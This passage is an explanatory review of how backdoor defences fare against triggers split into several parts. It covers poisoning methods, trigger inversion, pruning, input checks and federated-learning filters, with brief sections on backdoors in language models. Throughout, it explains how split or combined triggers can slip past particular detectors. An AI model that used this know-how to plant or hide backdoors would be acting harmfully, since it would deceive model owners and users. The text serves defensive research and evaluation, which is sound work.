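# How well backdoor defences hold up against triggers made of several parts

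## Backdoors, triggers and the ways a trigger can be divided

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Many defences assume a single, uniform trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels. An attacker can instead build the trigger from several parts, each too weak or incomplete to look like a trigger alone. Published results differ on how much this helps the attacker, partly because researchers use the same words for quite different designs.

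### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They used a system that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some training photographs of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". Then they trained the model on the originals and the altered copies together. Training adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels, and a rule that links the square to "speed limit" fits the altered copies.

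"Speed limit" is the target label here, and the altered copies are the poisoned examples. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On photographs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so an owner who tested it on ordinary photographs would probably have accepted it. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

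The attacker wants the trigger to work and the model's accuracy on clean inputs to stay almost the same. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls these goals effectiveness and imperceptibility. Even a visible trigger, such as a bright yellow square, can be imperceptible in this sense.

### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that a model classifies correctly. If a classifier with ten classes is tested on 10,000 such images, 1,000 in each class, and gets 9,300 right, its clean accuracy is 93%.

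The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the "distributed backdoor attack", first removes the test images that already belong to the target class. In the example, that leaves 9,000 images. If the model assigns 8,100 of them to the target label, the ASR is 90%. If the target class were left in, a clean model that ignored the trigger would still score about 9% by recognising that class correctly.

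The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. With 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, it is 1%. At the same rate, the number of images containing each pattern can differ tenfold, depending on how the attacker distributes the patterns. One attack in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) divides the poisoned images evenly among the triggers, so ten triggers at an overall rate of 1% would have 50 images each. If the attacker instead puts ten parts into each poisoned image, every part appears in all 500.

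### Two training settings

In the simpler setting, one party trains the model on one dataset. The attacker either slips poisoned examples into that dataset or controls the whole training run and hands over the finished model, as in the traffic-sign case.

The other setting is federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it with phones and tablets in mind, whose users' photographs and typing are too private or too bulky to upload. Training runs in rounds:

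1. A server sends the current model to a random selection of participants.
2. Each of them trains it further on local data and sends back the result, never the data.
3. The server averages what comes back, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

In the version of McMahan and colleagues, known as federated averaging, each participant's weight in the average is proportional to its number of training examples. Xie and colleagues use a version with equal weights:

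G′ = G + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the current shared model, Lᵢ is participant i's model after local training, n is the number of participants in the round, and η sets how far the server moves towards their average. With ten participants and η = 1, a single malicious update has a tenth of the weight in the average, and honest updates in later rounds weaken the backdoor further. But the server never sees the poisoned images, which helps the attacker. The server's operator also cannot ensure that every participant is honest when there are millions of them, according to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018).

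### Where the division can lie

Xie and colleagues divide an image trigger by region, breaking one pattern into small rectangles that each serve as a part. The attack in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides the trigger by colour instead, with one part in each of the image's red, green and blue channels.

Another option is to combine different kinds of image change. Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, apply several trigger functions to the same picture one after another, so that the poisoned image is

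Bₘ(… B₂(B₁(x)))

where x is the clean image and each B is a different sort of alteration, for instance a patch, a slight warp or a faint overlay. The parts may cover the same pixels. What separates them is the technique, and each technique has its own trigger strength, meaning how far it moves the image from its clean version. For an overlay the strength is the blend ratio; for a warp it depends on how strongly the picture bends and on the grid that controls the bending. Vu and colleagues turn down the strength of each part and rely on the combination to activate the backdoor.

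A prompt to a language model often has an instruction field and an input field, and *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) puts one trigger word in each. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) spreads the parts over the turns of a conversation. Part of a trigger can also be a property of the whole text, such as its length. One attack in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) requires the input to start with a certain string and exceed a certain length.

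In federated learning, a trigger can also be divided according to who plants its parts. In Xie and colleagues' attack, each malicious participant poisons its own data with only one part. The complete pattern never appears in anyone's training data, and the attacker assembles it only when using the backdoor. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge about such attacks, point out that attackers can cooperate without splitting the trigger. Several malicious participants can all use the complete trigger and coordinate only the updates they send. They can also hold overlapping parts, so that losing one participant does not remove a part altogether.

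Spreading a trigger's parts over more participants usually also gives the attacker more resources. Lian and colleagues count these resources as the attacker budget: the number of malicious participants, the updates they submit, the poisoned examples behind those updates, their total weight in the average, and the trigger pixels they carry.

### Four designs under one name

Knowing where the parts sit does not tell a defender what they do together. The label "multi-trigger" covers at least four answers.

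In one design, the backdoor activates only when all the parts are present. Huang and colleagues want this because it lowers the chance that an ordinary user sets off the backdoor by typing one of the words. A model trained only on complete triggers may learn to react to a single word, so they add examples that contain some of the trigger words but keep the correct answer. With n parts, each in its own field, there are 2ⁿ − 2 combinations to cover that contain some but not all of the parts, or 2 for two parts and 14 for four.

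The opposite design uses several complete triggers, each able to activate the backdoor alone. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, give every target label several such triggers, because a backdoor with a single trigger fails if a defender destroys that trigger. If a defender destroys one of five complete triggers, the other four still work, whereas destroying one part of a trigger that needs all its parts disables the whole backdoor.

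Another design uses different triggers for different targets. The colour-channel paper includes both this design and the kind that requires all parts of the trigger together. In its "N-to-N" attack, a pattern in the red channel produces one wrong label and a pattern in another channel produces a different one. In its "N-to-One" attack, all three channels must carry their patterns to produce a single wrong label. A single trigger can also have several targets. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label every digit as the next one up when one trigger was present, which gives ten target labels.

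Partial composition falls between the first two designs. The full trigger works and no single part reaches the threshold for success, but some incomplete sets of parts work to a degree. Attackers often get this result, though they seldom aim for it.

The names used in the literature do not match these divisions. Vu and colleagues use "multi-trigger" for a combined trigger meant to activate only when every component is present. Li and colleagues mostly use it for several complete triggers in one dataset, though their "hybrid" attack blends several patterns into one. In *LoRAScan*, a paper on detecting backdoors in add-ons for language models, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) use "multi-trigger" for triggers that each work alone and "composite trigger" for keys that must all be present. A result for one kind is weak evidence about the other, so readers have to check how the triggers are constructed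 before comparing numbers.

The way a trigger is built may not determine how the model responds to its parts, because the model can learn something other than what the attacker intended. Vu and colleagues noticed that a model may rely on one component and ignore the rest. To discourage this, they added training images with a single component and the correct label. Xie and colleagues' federated attack has no such images. Each of its poisoned images pairs one part with the target label, which if anything teaches the model to respond to single parts.

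### Testing every subset of the parts

The remedy is to measure the ASR for each selection of parts as well as for the full set. Lian and colleagues define this subset ASR. Number the parts from 1 to k, let S be any selection of them, and write x ⊕ S for the input x with those parts added. If f is the model and t the target label, then

ASR(S) = Pr[ f(x ⊕ S) = t ]

where the probability runs over test inputs x whose true label is not t. The full set gives the ordinary ASR. Two thresholds then turn the numbers into classes: τ, the level that counts as success, and a lower level ε, at or below which a selection counts as having failed. Lian and colleagues set τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2.

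- The parts are jointly required ("necessary composition" in their wording) if the full set reaches τ and every smaller set stays at or below ε.
- They are independently effective if at least one part reaches τ alone.
- The model shows partial composition if the full set reaches τ and neither of the other descriptions fits.

If the full set falls short of τ, Lian and colleagues treat the backdoor as not implanted and stop there. Here are three invented models whose triggers have parts a, b and c.

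| Parts present | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| c | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| a and b | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| a and c | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| b and c | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| a, b and c | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In Model 1 the parts are jointly required, since the best incomplete set reaches only 0.15. Model 2 has an independently effective part, a, which is enough to put it in that class even though b and c achieve little without a. Model 3 shows partial composition, because no single part comes near 0.8 but several incomplete sets are well above 0.2. The pair b and c passes 0.8, but this does not change the class because the test for independent effectiveness applies only to single parts.

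The classes are fairly coarse. If b and c together reached 0.25 in Model 1, it would move to partial composition and join Model 3, which it hardly resembles. Model 2 would also move there if τ were 0.95. The subset figures are therefore more informative than the class name. Still, an evaluator who tests only the complete trigger sees 0.96, 0.97 and 0.96, and cannot tell that removing part a would ruin the backdoor in Model 1 but leave a pair that works 83% of the time in Model 3.

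Several kinds of evidence can help show whether dividing a trigger defeats a defence. Analysing a defence's assumptions can show where it might fail, though a defence sometimes works even when its assumptions don't hold. Theory can explain the effect of trigger strength in simplified models, and a proof covers every trigger within its stated limits. Controlled experiments show what happened with particular data, models and attacks. An audit of the literature can show whether the published comparisons support the claims based on them.

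## What each family of defences assumes about the trigger

Defenders rarely see the trigger, so each family of defences searches for traces of a backdoor in the trained model, its training data, a newly arrived input or a batch of updates from participants. A split trigger might evade a defence at the step where the trigger's size or uniformity matters. Some methods cannot work without the assumption they make at that step. For others, the assumption comes only from the experiments, because the inventors tested the method on a small square and later writers took it to be a method for finding small squares.

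### Searching for the trigger in pixel space

Trigger inversion means searching by optimisation for a pattern that activates a suspected backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the first such method for a defender who has a finished model and some correctly labelled images, but no access to the training data. Making a clean classifier label every image as a stop sign takes a large change to the images. If the model has a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough, so the change needed is no larger than the trigger. The defender therefore finds, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to all images, and checks whether one label needs a suspiciously small change.

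A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a label t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The loss ℓ falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to t. The penalty |m| is the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm), so it falls as the mask shrinks. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

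This gives one mask norm per label. The defender takes the median of these norms, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of label i is then

|normᵢ − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its norm is below the median and its index exceeds 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2.

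### An example with ten labels

In an invented example, a classifier sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten labels and has a backdoor to one of them. For the nine other labels, the search finds masks with norms of 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. If the trigger is a compact block of 16 pixels, the search might recover a mask with a norm of 14. The median of the ten norms is 61 and the median distance from it is 6, so the score's denominator is 1.4826 × 6, or about 8.9. The target label's norm is 47 below the median, so it scores 47 / 8.9, or about 5.3, and the defender flags it.

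The same calculation for three split triggers gives these results:

| Trigger | Recovered norm | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 16 pixels | 14 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Four pixels in each corner, all 16 needed | 14 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Four blocks of 12 pixels, all 48 needed | 46 | 1.7 | No |
| Four blocks of 12 pixels, one block enough | 11 | 5.6 | Yes |

The distance between the parts doesn't affect this calculation, because the penalty depends only on the total masked area. The third trigger escapes detection because of the total area that the model requires. With these nine labels, a recovered norm is flagged only if it falls below about 43. The fourth trigger covers as many pixels as the third, but the search needs to find only one effective block. Triggers whose parts are all required should therefore be harder for Neural Cleanse to detect than triggers whose parts each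 work alone.

Wang and colleagues' tests with larger triggers fit this account. On GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, they used a white square as the trigger and enlarged it step by step. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels (about 19% of the image), the norm of the infected label's mask was no longer distinguishable from those of the other labels. On a face dataset with 1,283 labels, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image, because the uninfected labels there needed much larger masks.

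Still, the size of the attacker's trigger doesn't reliably predict the size of the pattern the search will recover. One of the face-recognition models tested had a watermark trigger with a mask norm of 3,598, but the search found a pattern with a norm of 574 that activated the same backdoor. The model had learned to respond to much less than the attacker put in. The search could also recover a much smaller pattern when a large trigger is split into parts.

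### What Neural Cleanse needs

Neural Cleanse needs a single mask and a single pattern that work on nearly every image. This requirement is broader than the patch that Vu and colleagues describe it as assuming, because several patches in fixed positions also meet it, as does a fixed overlay. A warp doesn't meet it, because a warp moves pixels around and its effect depends on what the image shows.

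Xu, Huang and colleagues tested this difference in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (2024), using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained ten models per attack, each with a different target label, and ran every inversion method five times on each model. Neural Cleanse identified the target in all 50 trials for both a patch and a semi-transparent overlay. It succeeded in 16% of trials with a warp, 18% with a pattern that changed from image to image, and 16% with a trigger made by reducing the number of colours. Guessing would succeed in 10%. For a trigger that combines a patch, an overlay and a warp, the outcome should depend on whether the backdoor still works without the warp.

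Dividing a trigger by colour channel should make less difference. The mask applies one value per pixel to all three colour channels, so three parts stacked on the same pixels need no larger a mask than one part. The division alone therefore cannot explain why two CIFAR-10 models in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* scored only 0.81 and 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model.

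The anomaly index also works only when most labels are clean, because the median has to represent a clean label. When Wang and colleagues gave more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels their own triggers, the index stopped working, although every infected label still had a smaller mask than every clean one. An attacker can cause this failure by using several complete triggers for different targets, without splitting any trigger into parts.

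Some failures are unrelated to the trigger. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can get stuck in a poor solution and miss the patches it was designed to find. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a label nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern resembled an aeroplane. The index also becomes unstable when all the masks are about the same size. If the MAD in the ten-label example were 0.5, a norm 2 below the median would score 2.7 and count as a backdoor. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) avoids this by setting a minimum deviation of 5% of the median. Index values near 2 are hard to compare across papers unless each paper reports how it handled such cases.

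After flagging a label, the defender can train the model on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered pattern. Wang and colleagues found that this "unlearning" reduced the ASR below 7% in all six of their models. They also tried removing the neurons that the recovered pattern activated most. In one face-recognition model, this cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Similarly, a repair based on one recovered part of a split trigger could leave the other parts working.

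### Searching through the model's features

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues argued that earlier inversion methods miss triggers such as a change of artistic style because they look for fixed patterns in the image. Their method instead searches the model's internal features, the numbers its middle layers compute from an image. Xu and colleagues' method, BTI-DBF, also uses features but starts from those of clean images, which the defender can observe directly.

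The method splits the model into two parts. The convolutional layers, Sₐ, turn the image into features, and the final layers, S_b, turn those features into a label.

1. The defender learns a mask m over the features by minimising L(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y), where L is the classification loss, y is the correct label and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The features that m keeps should be enough for correct answers, while those it leaves out should give wrong ones. The features left out are the suspected backdoor features.
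2. The defender then trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. Training keeps the benign features of the two images close together and pushes the suspected backdoor features apart, within a limit on how much the image may change.

The generator can alter each image differently, so one method can reproduce a patch, a warp or a mixture of both. The method also doesn't search each label separately or compare mask sizes, so it avoids the step that the 48-pixel trigger exploited in the example above. In Xu and colleagues' trials, BTI-DBF found the right target at least 98% of the time for all six attacks, including the three on which Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing.

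The method of Xu and colleagues needs backdoor features that a mask can separate from the benign ones. They accept that it relies on latent separability to some extent, though it still reduced the ASR below 5% for an attack that weakens this separation. *BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in the method's first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, and the objective favours a larger mask, so every entry can become 1. That leaves no suspected backdoor features for the generator to push apart.

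Later tests give conflicting results on how much this matters. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovered a patch well but, for a blended overlay, produced something quite unlike the real trigger. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, BTI-DBF came closer to the overlay than any other method. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports another failure, with a dense pattern over the whole image. The model classified the generated images about evenly across all the classes, so the generator had not found the backdoor. The paper suggests that the pattern overlaps too much with clean content for a mask to separate them, but did not test this explanation.

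*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compared many attacks and found that those with prominent backdoor features were more vulnerable to defences. This applies equally to single and split triggers. Splitting a trigger should help against BTI-DBF only if it makes the backdoor use the same features as ordinary images, and an attacker can also design a single trigger to do that.

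*UNICORN* (2023) is a less flexible feature-space method because it requires the trigger to produce a specific value along one "compromised" direction in the model's activations, whatever the image shows. If each part of a trigger works on its own, the parts could produce different values, and a search for a single value might then find only one part.

### Removing neurons

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons of one layer by their average activation, and removes the least active. This assumes that the backdoor occupies neurons that clean images leave idle. The defender then fine-tunes the model, training it briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy. According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), fine-tuning can also weaken the backdoor in neurons that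 clean and triggered images share.

Fine-pruning works only if the backdoor sits in neurons that are idle on clean images, or at least in neurons that fine-tuning will change. The shape and number of triggers don't matter in themselves, so a backdoor triggered by four bright patches that each activate a few idle neurons should be as easy to remove as one triggered by a single patch. A backdoor triggered by a slight warp, with or without some sharpening, might survive, because such changes resemble ordinary variation between photographs and probably activate neurons that clean images use too. Pruning would then lower accuracy on clean images before it removed the backdoor.

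Wang and colleagues' experiments with Neural Cleanse show how redundant backdoor neurons can be. The 1% of neurons most closely tied to the backdoor were enough to activate it, but disabling it in the traffic-sign model required removing about 30% of the layer, because lower-ranked neurons could still activate it. The researchers ranked neurons by their response to the recovered trigger, which a defender using fine-pruning does not have.

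Results under the name "fine-pruning" also need checking, because some researchers prune the model but skip the fine-tuning. *Temporal Poisoning* does this openly and calls its version "pruning". A backdoor that survives pruning alone might not survive pruning followed by fine-tuning. For split triggers in federated learning, Lian and colleagues found no published test of fine-pruning.

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) separates clean and backdoor neurons in two steps. The defender first trains the model to make mistakes on a small set of clean images, which damages the neurons responsible for normal classification. The defender then learns a mask over the neurons that restores accuracy on the same images. Neurons that contribute nothing to this recovery are suspected backdoor neurons, and the defender removes them.

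RNP makes no assumption about the trigger's form either. It fails if the same neurons serve both the normal task and the backdoor, because either the recovery step keeps those neurons or removing them ruins the model. Vu and colleagues' correctly labelled single-component images could increase this overlap, because the model must also handle each component during normal classification, though the RNP procedure doesn't guarantee this effect.

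### Grouping the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Activation clustering records the activations of the model's last hidden layer for every example with a given label, then uses them to divide the examples into two clusters. If none of the examples are poisoned, the division should be fairly arbitrary. If some are, they should end up together in an unusually small or well-separated cluster, because the model classifies them by the trigger and the others by their content.

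Spectral signatures looks for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, the defender subtracts the average representation μ and finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. Each example gets the score

s(x) = ((R(x) − μ) · v)²

where R(x) is the model's internal representation of x. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

Both methods depend on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the representation, and both work best if the poisoned examples form one group. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples under a label carry the trigger, which shifts their representation by a distance d in a single direction. This adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along that direction. Now suppose the attacker splits these examples into k equal groups and gives each group a different part of the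 trigger, and each part shifts the representation by d at right angles to the other shifts. The variance added along any one direction is then at most (ε/k)d². With ε = 0.1 and k = 4, the added variance falls from 0.09d² to 0.025d². Ordinary differences between clean images could hide this smaller increase more easily.

This applies only when different poisoned examples carry different parts. If every poisoned image contains all the parts, as in Vu and colleagues' attack, the examples still share a trigger and can form one group. Making the parts fainter doesn't necessarily bring that group closer to the clean images, because the model has to represent the full combination distinctly enough to change its answer. An attacker can also target latent separability directly with a single trigger.

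A server in federated learning has no such data to group, so it can use neither method.

### Checking one input at a time

The next three defences run while the model is in use and check whether an input carries a trigger. STRIP blends the input with several clean images, one at a time, and records the model's prediction for each blend. If a photograph of a dog has no trigger, blending it separately with images of a ship, a truck and a cat should give varied or uncertain predictions. If a trigger is present and survives the blending, the model should keep predicting the target label.

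STRIP measures this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, averaged over the blends, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. An unusually low average suggests a trigger. If the model gives two classes 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 97% to one of ten classes and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.29 bits.

A defence that blends an input with other images and checks whether the predictions stay the same assumes that the trigger is strong enough to work on top of another image. The trigger need not be a single pattern. A weak trigger whose parts are all required could evade this check, because losing any one part disables it. If each of four parts survived 90% of the blends, independently of the others, all four would survive in only 66% of them, and the predictions would vary more. If each part works on its own, the trigger is harder to disrupt, because one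 surviving part is enough to produce the target label.

TeCo, short for corruption robustness consistency, applies several kinds of corruption to the input, such as noise, blur and compression, at increasing severity, and records the level at which each kind changes the predicted label. These levels tend to be similar for clean images. A triggered image may keep its trigger under heavy noise but lose it under a slight blur, and TeCo detects the trigger from this difference. The method comes close to requiring that the trigger use a single technique, because a patch, a warp and an overlay each have their own weaknesses. Combining them could make the levels more similar if the backdoor still works after losing a part. If the backdoor needs every part, any corruption that destroys one disables it, and the levels may also be similar because the trigger is fragile under every corruption.

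Scaled prediction consistency multiplies all the pixel values by 2, 3, 4 and so on, capped at the maximum brightness. Clean images soon become unrecognisable, and the model changes their label. A triggered image often keeps the target label, so this defence treats a consistent label as a sign of a trigger. Vu and colleagues tested their attack against a later version, MSPC, which needs no hand-set threshold or extra clean data.

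### Why one setting may not pass both checks

Vu and colleagues point out that evading TeCo conflicts with evading the scaling check. A trigger that withstands every corruption gives even results under TeCo, but it is also likely to withstand scaling, which the scaling check treats as suspicious. In the invented figures below, the corruption columns give the severity, from 1 to 5, at which the label changed, or 6 if it never did. The "spread" is the standard deviation of the four levels.

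| Input | Noise | Blur | Compression | Low contrast | Spread | Scaled copies that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 1 of 5 |
| Ordinary trigger | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.28 | 5 of 5 |
| Very robust trigger | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Very fragile trigger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 of 5 |

TeCo and the scaling check both catch the ordinary trigger. Strengthening the trigger until no corruption destroys it evades TeCo, but the scaling check still catches it. A trigger weak enough to be destroyed by any corruption or by scaling evades both checks, but slight compression or a change of lighting is then enough to stop the attack. Vu and colleagues hope to evade both checks without making the attack this fragile. They combine components made with different techniques, so that no corruption affects all of them and none is strong enough to withstand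 scaling.

Their argument shows that evading both checks is hard, but not that it is impossible. The two checks alter the image in different ways, so a trigger might resist blur and noise but disappear when the picture gets brighter. A faint overlay on a light background would disappear once the pixels reached maximum brightness, whereas a warp might survive because brightening doesn't move any pixels. How hard it is to evade both checks depends on the model and on both detection thresholds.

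### Filtering updates in federated learning

The four filters below examine the participants' updates, not inputs, so they can't rely on direct assumptions about the trigger. They rely on assumptions about the participants, and splitting a trigger affects them only by changing the updates.

**Krum** assumes that honest updates lie close together. With n updates, of which up to f may be malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

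**FLAME** compares the directions of the updates, groups similar ones and discards those outside the majority group. It then limits the length of the remaining updates and adds random noise. These last two steps also appear in formal guarantees against backdoors.

**FoolsGold** keeps a history of each participant's updates and gives less weight to participants whose histories are too similar. It assumes that honest participants have different data, while fake accounts controlled by one attacker share the same goal.

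**FLTrust** requires a small clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it to produce a reference update, then rescales each participant's update to the reference's length and weights it by max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between that update and the reference.

Splitting the trigger among attackers should help them against FoolsGold but probably hurt them against Krum. Suppose three of ten participants are malicious. Krum then favours updates that are close to their five nearest neighbours. If all three attackers train on the complete trigger, their updates are likely to resemble each other, so each update has two close neighbours that improve its score. Training on different parts would probably move the updates apart and reduce this advantage. FoolsGold uses similarity between updates to detect attackers, so training on different parts should make them harder to detect.

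FoolsGold looks for participants whose updates resemble each other, so giving each attacker a different part of the trigger can help them evade it. How much this helps depends on what the updates still have in common, since all the attackers push the model towards the same target label. Suppose each malicious update is the sum of a shared component for the label and a component for the attacker's own part of the trigger. If the two are equally long and all the components are at right angles, the cosine similarity between two attackers' updates is 0.5, compared with 1 if they used the same trigger. Whether 0.5 is low enough to evade FoolsGold depends on how similar the honest participants' updates are to each other. A single attacker with the complete trigger is also hard for FoolsGold to detect, because there is no other malicious update to compare it with.

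The prediction is less clear for FLAME and FLTrust. An update trained on a small part of the trigger may differ less from the honest updates, which would help it pass both filters. But the model also has to learn the target label from a weaker signal, and that could require an equally large change.

Lian and colleagues list which distributed attacks researchers have tried on each defence. The FLAME paper includes Xie and colleagues' split trigger in its evaluation. The FoolsGold paper tests its defence against fake accounts, and Xie and colleagues later tried their attack on it. The FLTrust paper uses a backdoor that enlarges the malicious updates, and only later papers about attacks tested FLTrust with split triggers. Lian and colleagues stress that an entry in their list means that a defence was tested, not that it succeeded. A missing entry also doesn't mean that a split trigger violates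 the method's assumptions.

Attackers can also get around these filters without changing the trigger. Some attacks in Lian and colleagues' survey shrink or rotate each malicious update while keeping their sum the same, so each update looks harmless but the combined effect remains. Secure aggregation, a privacy technique that shows the server only the combined update, hides the information that all four filters need.

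## What theory says about trigger strength and attack success

An attacker who weakens the parts of a trigger to evade a defence still needs them to activate the backdoor. Whether they do depends on how the model combines them, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

### How parts add up in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and chooses the target label if the total passes a threshold. Adding a part p to an image x shifts this score by w · p, whatever the image shows, so the shifts of several parts simply add up:

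w · (x + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) = w · x + w · p₁ + w · p₂ + w · p₃ + w · p₄

A clean image's margin is the distance from its score to the threshold. If the average margin is 1 and each of four trigger parts shifts the score by 0.3, one part is too weak to succeed on an average image. Three parts shift the score by 0.9, which is still too little for the average image but enough for any image with a margin below 0.9. All four shift it by 1.2 and succeed on the average image.

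If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, then k parts give an ASR of Φ((0.3k − 1) / 0.2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table also includes a nonlinear model in which the shift grows with the square of the number of parts.

| Parts present | Shift, linear | ASR, linear | Shift, squared | ASR, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | under 0.1% | 0.075 | under 0.1% |
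| 2 | 0.60 | 2% | 0.30 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 31% | 0.675 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 84% | 1.20 | 84% |

In the linear model, three parts succeed on 31% of inputs, which counts as partial composition under the thresholds of Lian and colleagues. A linear model should show partial composition unless the margins are unusually uniform. If the margins had a standard deviation of 0.1, three parts would succeed on only 16% of inputs and four on 98%, so the parts would count as jointly required. Three parts can fail on every input and four succeed on every input only if a single part shifts the score by more than the gap between the largest and smallest margins.

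When margins vary more than that, a model can require all four parts of a trigger only if its rule is nonlinear, so that the fourth part adds more when the other three are present. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes how such a rule can arise. In its model, a neuron that learns its own features develops a trigger detector whose response grows with the square of the displacement along the trigger's direction. A purely linear model develops no such detector. If four equal parts make up the displacement, three of them produce three quarters of the displacement but only nine sixteenths of the response, as in the "squared" columns. The paper analyses an undivided trigger, so applying its result to parts is an extrapolation.

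Some nonlinear rules instead let any one part of the trigger activate the backdoor by itself, and a model trained only on complete triggers may still learn such a rule. An attacker who wants the backdoor to require the parts together therefore needs a model that can represent that requirement and training examples that teach it, such as the correctly labelled examples with incomplete triggers that both Huang and colleagues and Vu and colleagues add.

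### When the division makes a difference

If the attacker always applies the parts together, they are mathematically one trigger. For example, four added patterns sum to a single pattern, η = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄, and the poisoned version of an image x is x + η. Nothing in the training data or test inputs shows that η was made from four patterns. A patch, a warp and an overlay applied in sequence are also one trigger, because together they form one function of the image.

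A full trigger can also be much stronger than any one of its parts. If four parts of equal area sit on separate pixels and each has a Euclidean length of 1, the full trigger has a length of 2 and four times the masked area of one part. Reporting only the strength of each part therefore understates how far the full trigger moves the image.

Splitting a trigger into parts that always appear together can still help an attacker evade a defence that searches a restricted family of patterns, such as small masks. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs some restriction of this kind, because without assumptions a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats. The poisoned pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, but adding a hat to other images then shifted the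 model's predictions towards "cat".

The division also matters if different poisoned images carry different parts, as in Xie and colleagues' federated attack. A simple regression model gives an idea of the effect. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, fit a linear regression to random data with labels of −1 and +1. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share θ of the examples and changes their labels to +1. With almost no regularisation, the average output on a triggered input is proportional to

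α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

The same kind of calculation works for four parts at right angles to each other, each with strength a. With plenty of data, the four parts together shift the output by 4θa² / (1 + 4θa²) if every poisoned example carries all of them, and by θa² / (1 + θa²/4) if each poisoned example carries only one. For a total poisoning rate of 4%, the shifts are as follows, with the target label at 1:

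| Strength of each part | Trained together: one part | Trained together: all four | Trained separately: one part | Trained separately: all four |
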